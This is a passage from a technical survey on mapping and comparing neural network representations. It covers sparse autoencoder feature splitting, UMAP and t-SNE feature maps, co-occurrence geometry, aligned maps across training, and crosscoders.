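Larger SAEs often have several narrower features in place of a broad one, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, which was active on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

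Two of the three features were easy to explain, since one responded more strongly to letters and the other to digits. The digit feature also made another digit less likely to come next, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. The third feature's pattern was unclear until the researchers decoded its strongest examples, which, unlike those of the other two, contained readable text.

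On a UMAP of the features from all three SAEs, the base64 features formed one cluster and the Arabic script features formed another. To trace which features had split, Bricken and colleagues compared when features were active instead of using the map. For each pair of features, they computed the cosine similarity of the two features' activations twice, once on the tokens where the first feature fired and once on the tokens where the second fired, and kept the larger result.

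Suppose a broad feature is active on 100 tokens and a narrow one on four of them, both always with a strength of 1. Their cosine similarity is 4 / √(100 × 4), or 0.2, over all the tokens, but 1 over the four where the narrow feature is active. Comparing the features only on those four tokens therefore detects a narrow feature inside a broad one, even if the narrow one is rare.

Bricken and colleagues linked two features if the result exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph readable. Features could merge as well as split, so the graph was not a simple tree. A small SAE's features are therefore not always neat categories containing a larger SAE's features.

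Bricken and colleagues suspect that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight groups, and that a small SAE finds one broad feature for each group. If so, the number of features matters less than it might seem, and a small SAE could summarize a large model.

### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues explored their much larger SAEs one neighbourhood at a time, using cosine similarity to measure how close features were. Near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Anthropic lists Ghirardelli Square as another neighbour. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

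The features near one for immunology formed separate groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines. Features for legal and social immunity were some distance from the medical ones. The features near one for inner conflict did not form clean clusters, but those for balancing trade-offs were in a different area from those for guilt and reluctance.

A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE split into two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, while the smallest had nothing similar in that area. A small SAE can therefore leave out whole subjects as well as fine distinctions, which makes it a less reliable summary than Bricken and colleagues hoped.

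Whether an SAE has a feature for a concept depends largely on how common the concept is. Templeton and colleagues searched for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each word occurred in text similar to the training data. An SAE was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of active features. For the largest SAE, which had about 12 million active features, this threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

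A model may have a concept even if the SAE has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The model can also represent a concept by combining features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City, even if the map had no point for it.

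### Features that are active together

The researchers chose these neighbourhoods as examples. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested more systematically whether features with similar directions also tend to be active together. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and divided them into blocks of 256 tokens. They counted two features as occurring together if both fired in the same block, even on different tokens.

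They tried five measures of how strongly two features are associated. The one that best matched the features' directions was the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither does, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one does. Suppose each feature fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are unrelated, they will fire together in about 10 blocks, and phi is 0. If they fire together in 50, phi is 0.44. A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which both fire or neither does, is 0.82 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. It barely distinguishes the two cases because most of the agreement comes from blocks in which neither feature fires.

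Li and colleagues used these associations to divide the features into groups, which they call lobes, without using the decoder vectors. They then coloured a t-SNE map of the decoder vectors by lobe. With two lobes, features for code and mathematics were mostly in one part of the map and features for English text in the other. With three lobes, the English part divided into dialogue and other short texts on one side and scientific papers on the other.

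The map alone would be weak evidence, so they also ran two tests in the original space. The first compared the lobes with clusters based on the angles between decoder vectors, and the match was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled cluster labels gave. The second trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector. On features it had not seen, the classifier scored 74 standard deviations above what random directions gave.

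These tests leave little doubt that the relationship exists, but they don't show that it is strong. With 16,000 features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. In the vision model DINOv2, the same relationship was weak. The lobes also correspond to broad types of document, so they give little information about whether two features within the code lobe have related meanings.

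### Parallelograms and the shape of the whole cloud

Li and colleagues also looked for a finer pattern. If a model represents "capital of" as a fixed direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should match the step from Switzerland to Bern, so the four points should form a parallelogram. They clustered the differences between pairs of SAE features but found mostly noise.

To find out why, they examined the model's own activations in an early layer instead of SAE features. One main direction there represented word length, which can hide a relation that pairs of words share. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for a country and 2 for a capital, and another is the number of letters. The step from Austria to Vienna is (2, −1), and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (2, −7). The cosine similarity of the two steps is 0.68, but without the length coordinate it would be 1.

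Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labeled groups. The parallelograms became much clearer. Some improvement is expected, because the method used labels showing which word pairs shared a relation to find directions that grouped them. The improvement was also in activations, so it doesn't show that SAE features form parallelograms.

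On the largest scale, they measured how much the decoder vectors vary in each principal direction. If the features had no preferred directions, these variances (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix) would be roughly equal. Instead, they fell approximately as a power law:

$$\lambda_k \approx \lambda_1\,k^{-s}$$

The exponent $s$ was 0.47 at layer 12, but 0.24 at layer 0 and 0.25 at layer 24. At layer 12, the 100th-largest variance would therefore be about 11% of the largest, compared with 33% at layer 0. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions.

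If the power law held exactly at layer 12, the two largest principal components would still contain only about 8% of the variance in the top 100. A two-dimensional PCA map would therefore lose most of the differences between features, which is one reason to prefer UMAP or t-SNE for finding neighbours.

Li and colleagues also report that the features are most clustered in the middle layers. This claim is harder to interpret because they support it with lower values of their measure in those layers, even though higher values should mean more clustering.

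### Why related features are close together

Bricken and colleagues suggest that related features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*: the features occur together in the training data.

They trained a small autoencoder on passages from Wikipedia. Its input had 10,000 entries, one for each common word, with a 1 if the word appeared in the passage and a 0 if it didn't. The autoencoder had to compress this list and then rebuild it. If $w_i$ is the direction for word $i$ and $f_i$ is its entry, the rebuilt entry is

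$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum contains interference from other words, which can help if the words often occur together. Researchers had usually treated this interference as noise that a network should minimize. Suppose "Christmas" contributes 0.5 to its own entry, "December" and "winter" each contribute 0.3 to it, and the constant $b_i$ is −0.2. The rebuilt entry for "Christmas" is then 0.9 if all three words are present, 0.3 if only "Christmas" is present, and 0.1 if only "December" is present. Giving the three words similar directions therefore improves the result in a typical passage and causes only a small error in others.

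When the autoencoder compressed the words into 200 numbers, a UMAP of the words' directions showed clusters for sports, names and verbs. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers but returned when training also penalized large weights. The same words can therefore look more or less clustered depending on how the network was trained.

The autoencoder is far simpler than a language model, so these experiments provide only a possible explanation for clusters on feature maps. The two explanations also make different predictions about the two "the" features. These features have similar effects but rarely occur together, so only Bricken and colleagues' explanation predicts that they are close.

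### Circles and other shapes

The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder. In the Wikipedia text, January appears with February and December more often than with August, and PCA on the month words alone produces a similar circle. Prieto and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found circles for months and days of the week in real language models.

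Such shapes can also exist because the network calculates with them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities occurred together more often than others. The network still learned their coordinates, and two directions were enough to draw a recognizable map of the country. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only those two directions, and to 22% when they removed them.

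Both kinds of shape are hard to show on a feature map, which treats each direction as a separate item. Suppose a model represents the month as an angle $\theta$, using the vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. An SAE might learn twelve features, one every 30 degrees. Features for adjacent months would have a cosine similarity of 0.87, and features for months half a year apart would have a similarity of −1. UMAP might draw the features as a ring, cut the ring open, or squeeze it into a small clump among thousands of other features. The labels would identify the twelve months but wouldn't show that the model represents them as positions on one circle.

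Circles are compatible with the view that networks represent concepts linearly. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, features can have several dimensions under a suitable definition of linearity, as long as they can be added to other features and their size represents intensity. But a map with one point per direction doesn't show which points belong to the same multidimensional feature.

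### Maps made from explanations

The map of explanations by Marcílio-Jr and Eler is part of a tool called Concept Explorer and covers features from SmolLM2, a small open language model. The researchers ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2 to find passages from which GPT-5 mini wrote the explanations. The text model nomic-embed-text then turned each explanation into a list of numbers, and a method called HUMAP arranged these lists on several linked maps.

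HUMAP first builds UMAP's weighted graph of neighbours. If $p_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between points $i$ and $j$, a random walk moves from $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$T_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_m p_{im}}$$

A random walk from a point with edges of weight 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 therefore follows them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The points that the walks visit most become landmarks, which form a smaller and coarser map. HUMAP treats two landmarks as similar if their neighbourhoods overlap, and it can repeat the process to make still coarser maps. It uses more random walks to assign each landmark a region of influence on the level below. A user can select a landmark to see a new map of the points in its region.

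In one example, a landmark for symbols and markers had 20 features in its region. The more detailed map separated programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators. These maps are easier to read than thousands of overlapping points. But the walks visit well-connected points most, so a feature with an unusual explanation may not become a landmark. Someone looking for rare concepts may have to search the lower levels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler suggest that a small region of influence often indicates a rare feature, but the region's size depends on how many explanations are similar and doesn't measure how often the feature is active.

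Because the positions come only from the explanations, closeness on this map reflects the similarity of the features' explanations under the text model. A language model with completely different feature directions but the same explanations would have an identical map. Such a map is still useful for finding features on a subject, and it could combine features from different layers, whose directions belong to different spaces.

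Errors in the explanations also affect the map. The prompt to GPT-5 mini used double angle brackets to mark the token that activated the feature. One explanation describes tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and another describes symbols inside such brackets. GPT-5 mini seems to have treated the researchers' markup as part of the text. The group of placeholder markers in the example above also includes double angle brackets, so part of that group may come from the prompt instead of SmolLM2.

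Reasonable explanations of the same feature can vary. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, shows three explanations of one Gemma 2 9B feature, each by a different language model. One refers to immune systems and their components, another to immune responses, receptors and molecular recognition, and the third to technical terms from immunology. A text model could put the feature in three somewhat different places, depending on which explanation it used. Some labels are much worse, but a text model would still give them positions on the map. For example, Neuronpedia labels one Llama 3.3 70B feature "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which combines a fashion brand, the German for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French for trees.

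### Mapping only selected concepts

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue against showing every feature, because many are of poor quality or respond to unrelated things, and a map of all of them has too many overlapping points. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concepts and shows only the features that match them.

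The features came from Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 from each of its 26 layers, or about 1.7 million in all. They were compared with two lists of concepts. One had 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and the other had 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines. The tool selects a feature if a text model scores the similarity between the feature's explanation and a concept above 0.5. It then arranges the selected features by their decoder vectors in a UMAP map and a ball mapper graph, shown side by side.

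The graph can reveal errors in the UMAP map. In one case, three features about music albums were in the same node of the graph. Two of them were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP had separated them. In another node, features for sugar, honey and bees connected the food and animal categories.

Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in early layers and more separate in later ones. Across all the everyday concepts, UMAP showed two large clusters in the middle layers, while the graph showed several smaller ones. The extra clusters may be real, but they may also depend on the tool's default setting, which shrinks the balls until no node contains more than five features. Smaller balls tend to break a graph into more pieces.

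Choosing concepts in advance makes the map easier to read, but it limits discovery of features that few people would think to list, such as "base64 that contains readable text". The selection also relies on automatic explanations, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge as a key limitation. Searches for "fox" consistently returned a feature explained as being about Fox News, but its nearest neighbour was "wolf". The explanation may be too narrow, and the feature may respond to foxes in general. Running sentences about the animal through the model would help settle this.

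### How much a map depends on the SAE

Two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different features, and a map of one SAE doesn't show which of its features another would also learn. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size from two language models with different random starting points, matching each feature with the one in the other SAE whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Because the language models also differed, this result doesn't isolate the effect of retraining the SAE. Papadimitriou and colleagues isolated that effect in a model of images and text, and found that only the most used features reliably reappeared.

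The size of the SAE and the number of features it allows to be active also affect the map. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, makes these choices easier to study. For selected layers, it includes SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features, trained with targets of about 10, 50 or 150 active features per token. A single layer can therefore have a dozen SAEs and a dozen different maps. For one combination of settings, the collection also includes versions trained with other random seeds.

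Google DeepMind generally recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 features, but this is practical advice and doesn't mean the model itself has either number of features. Someone who finds an interesting cluster can check whether it also appears with another seed and another size. Comparing lists of nearest neighbours is safer than comparing the pictures, because UMAP may arrange even the same features differently.

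### Public maps and tests of what they suggest

Public collections of features are now far larger than the maps described above. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million features and other vectors, either by explanation or by running new text through a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announces a collection of SAEs and related tools for every size of Gemma 3, and reports that they have more than a trillion parameters in total. This is a collection rather than a map. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team now gives lower priority to fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

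In 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire released an interactive UMAP of features from a much larger model. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming and the sounds and letters of words. Features for formatting tokens and for repeated parts of chat data were often isolated. Goodfire suggests that one reason may be these tokens' unusually large activations, which would matter only if the projection compared the lengths of the vectors as well as their angles. Goodfire withdrew its interface in February 2026, but Neuronpedia now hosts the features.

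Researchers can test a feature by changing its activation and observing the model's output. Templeton and colleagues tested a feature that was active on code for functions that add numbers. They gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the feature to five times its usual maximum. The model answered 3 instead of 2, as if the function added the numbers. Goodfire increased the activation of a feature for talking like a pirate while Llama answered a question about the Andromeda galaxy. At a strength of about 0.5, the answer was fully in pirate style. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but the language model that graded the answers still gave a high score.

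These experiments tested individual features, not patterns on a map. Goodfire's map also shows a cluster of features for different kinds of behaviour, including cognitive biases, but Goodfire notes that it had not yet verified their distinct effects. Researchers could test this by increasing each feature in the cluster separately while the model answers the same set of questions, then asking people who don't know which feature was increased to identify the behaviour. They could do the same with features from elsewhere on the map and with random directions. If people could tell the behaviours apart, the features would have distinct effects. If the effects were also more similar within the cluster than outside it, closeness on the map would reflect something about how the model behaves. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) combines a map of features with controls for changing them, which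 would make such tests easier to run.

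## Comparing maps across layers, training and models

Putting two separately made maps side by side rarely shows what training changed or how two models differ. t-SNE and UMAP score a layout only by the distances between its points, so rotating or reflecting a map doesn't change its score. Two runs can also arrange distant clusters differently. The axes of two layers' activation spaces don't correspond either, and even two copies of one network trained from different random starts may use the same neuron for unrelated things.

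*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives the difficulty of comparing atlases as one reason they were inadequate for improving models. Similar features appeared in random places in the atlases of two layers, and Carter and colleagues found it hard to learn anything from the atlases of two slightly different models.

Maps can change a lot even when the network barely changes. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, trained a small classifier on the MNIST digits for 99 epochs (passes through the training data). The network began to stabilize at epoch 30, but t-SNE and UMAP still produced quite different maps for epochs 30, 31 and 32.

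Side-by-side maps are still in use. *DeformAr* (2025) compares Arabic and English language models before and after fine-tuning in separate UMAP figures. Such figures can suggest that words of one type form tighter groups after fine-tuning, but the direction in which a group seems to move between figures is not meaningful.

### Rotation and a shared start

The simplest remedy is to rotate one finished map to fit the other. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the positions of the same inputs on two centred maps, the orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that minimizes

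$$\lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F^2, \qquad Q^\top Q = I$$

which is the sum of the squared distances between matching points. The solution is $Q = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$.

Rotating or reflecting one map to fit another leaves every distance within it unchanged, so it cannot create false structure, but it also cannot make maps with different arrangements match. Suppose dogs, cats, cars and boats occupy the corners of a square, in that order. If the second map is the same square turned by 90 degrees, turning it back makes the two match exactly. No rotation or reflection can do this if cars and boats are swapped in the second map.

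Meyes and colleagues ran UMAP on the raw test images and used that layout as the starting positions for every layer of their classifiers. They then applied a Procrustes fit, with scaling, to match each layer's map to the previous one. Because the starting positions largely determine where distant clusters end up, two classes may stay in the same corners through all the layers only because they started there in the layout of the raw images. Repeating the maps from a different shared layout would show which positions depend on the starting layout.

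### Aligned UMAP and NeuroMapper

Aligned UMAP optimizes all the maps at once and penalizes points that move between them. In simplified form, with $C_t$ as UMAP's usual loss for map $t$, it minimizes

$$\sum_t C_t + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \big\lVert y_i^{(t)} - y_i^{(t+1)} \big\rVert^2$$

umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP*, part of the documentation of the standard UMAP program, recommends this over a shared start or a rotation for better alignment in general. It also warns that a larger $\lambda$ makes each individual map worse.

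The penalty can make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose a point's neighbours would place it at 0 in one epoch and at 10 in the next, and the loss includes the point's squared distance from each of these positions in the corresponding epoch. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss is lowest when the point is at 3.3 and then 6.7. The map shows the jump of 10 as a step of 3.3, and the point has already started moving in the epoch before the network changed.

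Animation smooths the changes between maps further. The documentation's example connects ten maps with smooth curves and renders 100 frames, so 90 of the frames show layouts that UMAP never produced.

*NeuroMapper* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a browser tool that uses aligned UMAP to play back the training of a ResNet-50 classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. At the network's fourth block, a well-trained model had one clear cluster per class, while an overfitted model's classes split into several pieces. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the overfitted model distinguishes too much between images of the same class. That is plausible, but UMAP can also introduce such splits itself, and aligning the epochs would carry a false split from one map to the next.

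### M-PHATE and the paths of neurons

Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, map neurons instead of inputs. Each point in their method, M-PHATE, is one neuron at one epoch. Its coordinates $T_{\tau i}$ are the activations of neuron $i$ at epoch $\tau$ over a fixed set of inputs, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. M-PHATE links these points in a graph with the weights

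$$K\big((\tau,i),(\upsilon,j)\big)=\begin{cases} \exp\!\big(-\lVert T_{\tau i}-T_{\tau j}\rVert^{\alpha}/\sigma_{\tau i}^{\alpha}\big) & \text{same epoch } (\tau=\upsilon)\\[2pt] \exp\!\big(-\lVert T_{\tau i}-T_{\upsilon i}\rVert^2/\epsilon^2\big) & \text{same neuron } (i=j)\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It then simulates random walks on the graph and uses multidimensional scaling to put two points close together if walks from them tend to end in the same places.

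Each neuron's identity is fixed, so the map shows its history as a path. The path can still jump, because a neuron that changes abruptly has a weak link to its earlier state. Two different neurons at different epochs are never linked directly, so the map may not show one neuron taking over another's function later in training.

Gigante and colleagues measured how well the map preserved neighbours for a digit classifier with 192 neurons over 300 epochs. For a neuron at a given epoch, 95% of the ten epochs at which its state was most similar were also among the ten nearest on its path. Only 26% of the ten neurons most similar to it in the same epoch were among the ten nearest on the map, compared with 6% for ordinary t-SNE and about 5% by chance. The paths are therefore much more reliable than the groups of neurons that seem to travel together.

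They also trained networks on five pairs of digits in turn, which tends to make networks forget the earlier pairs. They clustered the neurons on the map before and after each switch and measured how well the clusters agreed, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When all the digits shared one output layer, training with the Adam optimizer gave the lowest agreement (0.47, against 0.61 and 0.63 for two alternatives) and the highest final loss. Across all nine combinations of task and training method, lower agreement correlated with higher loss. But when each pair had its own output layer, Adam gave both the lowest agreement and the lowest loss, so a large change in the clusters does not always mean that the network has forgotten. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

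### Linear tours

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger avoid the problem of alignment during training by using a linear projection. The Grand Tour, a technique from 1985, slowly rotates the data in its original space and draws the first two coordinates:

$$y_i(t) = \text{the first two entries of } x_i\,G_t$$

where $G_t$ is a rotation matrix that changes smoothly over time. A viewer can stop the rotation and step through the epochs with $G$ fixed. An input then moves only if its activation vector changed, and an input that didn't change stays where it is. With t-SNE or UMAP, every point can move because some others did.

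The tour mainly showed the ten class probabilities at the end of a classifier. Each class has a corner in the plot, and an input that the network considers equally likely to belong to two classes falls halfway between their corners. The tour clearly showed that the MNIST network learned to recognize the digit 1 at epoch 14 and the digit 7 at epoch 21. Both changes were hard to spot on t-SNE and UMAP maps, where nearly everything moved.

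In a network trained on pictures of clothing, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots formed a triangle with most points near its edges, so the network usually confused only two of the three at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, which indicates confusion among all three. UMAP separated the three kinds of shoe but did not distinguish two-way from three-way confusion.

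Moving between layers is harder because the coordinates change. Suppose a layer takes two activations and reverses the sign of both, which rotates the data by 180 degrees. If an animation moves every point in a straight line from $x$ to $-x$, all the points meet at the origin halfway, although the distances between them are the same before and after. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger therefore split each linear layer into a rotation, a stretching and another rotation, and animate only the stretching. The intermediate frames still don't correspond to anything the network computes.

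A linear view can also place distant points on top of each other, so an apparent cluster has to be checked from other angles. This takes longer as the number of dimensions grows, and a layer of a large network has far more than ten. Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, first reduce each layer to 15 dimensions with UMAP, then use Procrustes to align the results and tour them. On one layer of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), UMAP's loss stopped improving after about eight dimensions, so reducing a layer to 15 dimensions should lose much less information than reducing it to two.

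Their usual yardstick is centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two layers relate the same inputs to one another. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two layers' activations, with the averages subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

It ignores rotations and works for layers with different numbers of neurons. But a single score does not show which inputs the layers represent differently, and Li and Scheidegger found that the score changed with the class of images they used. A similar score based on Procrustes was 0.810 between a layer of GoogLeNet and a layer of ResNet-50. The aligned views showed dogs, food and vehicles in matching places, but electronics, buildings and clothing formed a cluster in GoogLeNet and were scattered in ResNet-50.

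A score leaves out this kind of detail. However, each network had its own UMAP run, and rotating a map cannot rejoin a cluster that one run happened to split. In four smaller networks, Li and Scheidegger's score closely followed CKA on the original activations (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96), which supports the overall comparison more than any one cluster.

### A language model's development

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped a small language model at four points in its training. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers with eight attention heads each. They used susceptibilities instead of activations. The susceptibility of a head $C$ to a token $y$ after a context $x$ is

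$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\,\big]$$

To estimate a head's susceptibility for a token, researchers randomly disturb the trained weights, favouring disturbances that do little damage. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between $\phi_C$, the rise in the model's overall loss from changes to head $C$ alone, and $\ell_{xy} - L$, the loss on the token minus the overall loss. Suppose three equally likely disturbances of a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on "cat" by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 more than that. The covariance is 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because damaging the head hurts that prediction more than most, while a positive value suggests that the head hinders the prediction.

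Each point on the map is a token in its context. Wang and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets, 260,000 in all, and ran UMAP on them, using each token's susceptibilities for the 16 heads as its input coordinates.

The map was long and thin throughout training. One direction accounted for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. A token's position along this direction reflects whether the heads as a whole favour or suppress that token. The types of token were mixed together at first, but by step 17,500 they formed stripes.

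The map also became thicker between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as tokens that complete a repeated phrase (such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat") separated from the rest. Earlier studies of the same model found that the induction circuit, the attention heads that copy repeated phrases, forms at about this time. The second principal component's share of these tokens' variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% over the same steps. This measurement doesn't use UMAP, so the thickening is not just an artifact of the map.

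A less expected structure was a "spacing fin" of space and newline tokens that follow other spaces. Tokens further out along the fin had more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. The average susceptibilities also changed with the number of preceding spaces, so the model probably distinguishes long runs of spaces from short ones, though Wang and colleagues don't know how. The fin may be prominent partly because the tokenizer produces many separate spaces.

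To avoid reading too much into the maps, they varied UMAP's n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that did not appear at every setting. They limited their claims to large structures that depend on which points are close together, and warned against interpreting the exact shape. Arrows on each map mark a direction from the data, so readers can orient the maps even though UMAP's rotation is arbitrary.

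They also trained three more copies of the model. All four had similar stripes and a fin, but the fin separated from the main body during training in only two. The evidence that the fin exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it formed.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues relied on the map even less in a follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), where they write that "no claims are based solely on examining the UMAP". They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and built a graph of nearest neighbours in the original space. They then searched the graph for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. They found 510 clusters, such as variable names in mathematics and words that begin a sentence. Half of the clusters matched SAE features from a related model.

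Researchers can also use conductance to compare models without aligning anything. Gordon and colleagues kept the list of tokens in each cluster from the smallest model and recomputed the conductance in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters remained coherent, but this test cannot detect clusters that exist only in the larger models.

### A base model and its fine-tuned version on one map

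A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so its neurons largely correspond to the base model's, and a single UMAP run can map both models' activations. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) did this with four versions of a language model: the original, one with edited facts, one that was fine-tuned, and one that was edited and then fine-tuned. The edited model's activations largely overlapped with the original's. Fine-tuning the edited model moved its activations towards those of the model that had only been fine-tuned, which may help explain why some edits disappear.

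Measurements of the size and direction of the changes had already shown that fine-tuning altered the activations more than editing did. The map showed the same pattern and made it easy to see all four versions together. It did not establish that the movement caused the edits to disappear.

A joint map can also make a simple change look dramatic. Suppose the activations for a set of prompts are about 1 apart, and fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 5 to all of them. Each point's nearest neighbours then come from its own model, and UMAP would probably draw two islands. CKA would give a perfect score of 1, because it subtracts each model's average first and the prompts have kept the same relations to one another. *TopoAlign* keeps the two models' maps and Mapper graphs separate and highlights matching groups of words in both.

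Numerical measures can disagree even without a map. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96 throughout training. When the researchers passed the same activations through an existing SAE, the similarity of the SAE feature activations fell as low as 0.557. On one language task, this similarity fell from 0.740 to 0.602 at layer 22 between steps 400 and 1,600.

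A large component that all activations share could produce this gap. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but an SAE that treats the 10 as a constant and has one feature for each of the other entries would activate a different feature for each vector. The SAE features may therefore reflect a real change that barely affects the raw similarity. But an SAE also has thresholds, so a small change in activations can switch a feature on or off. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning changes would show how much of the drop comes from this sensitivity.

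### One dictionary for several models

If researchers train a separate SAE on each model, they have to work out which features correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for all the models. As *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains, it combines the models' activation vectors for the same input into a single list of feature activations, then uses a separate decoder to rebuild each model's vector. With $a^{m}$ as the activation vector of model $m$, a simple version is

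$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_e^{m} a^{m} + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat a^{m} = W_d^{m} f + b_d^{m}$$

A feature has the same number and activations in every model, but its decoder vector can differ. If the vector is long for one model and almost zero for another, the feature seems to belong only to the first. The same comparison can be made between layers of one network or stages of its training.

Two versions of a feature can differ even though they share a number. If a feature's decoder vector is (1, 0) early in training and (0, 1) later, the same inputs activate it but its effect on the model has completely changed. The angle between the decoder vectors would reveal this for two stages of the same model. Training also penalizes long decoder vectors, so a weak feature may vanish from one model's decoder and wrongly appear to be unique to the other.

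*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of training stages. One comparison used Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for the letters "ans", as in "vans", mattered less as training went on, with its relative effect falling from 0.53 to 0.33 to 0.15. Crosscoders trained on stages further apart had more features that were never active, and they reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

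*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to weights instead of activations. A language model's last matrix, the readout, has one row for each vocabulary token, and the dot product of that row with the final activation vector is the token's logit. The paper fitted one dictionary to every row at 32 stages of training in each of four models, explaining 81% to 92% of the variance. In the three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

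A model's activations and readout can develop at different times, which matters for comparisons based on its outputs. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early version of Pythia-1B scored "is" higher than "are". When He and colleagues combined the same activation vector with the finished model's readout, "are" scored higher.

A map based on such a dictionary could keep every feature in one place and change the size of its dot with the length of its decoder vector. The dots would show when each feature grew or faded, but comparing the dot sizes of two features would be misleading, because doubling a feature's activations and halving all its decoder vectors gives the same reconstruction. He and colleagues therefore divide each feature's lengths by their maximum. Fixed positions would hide any change in a feature's direction, so showing those changes would need a separate plot.

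## Interactive systems for exploring representations

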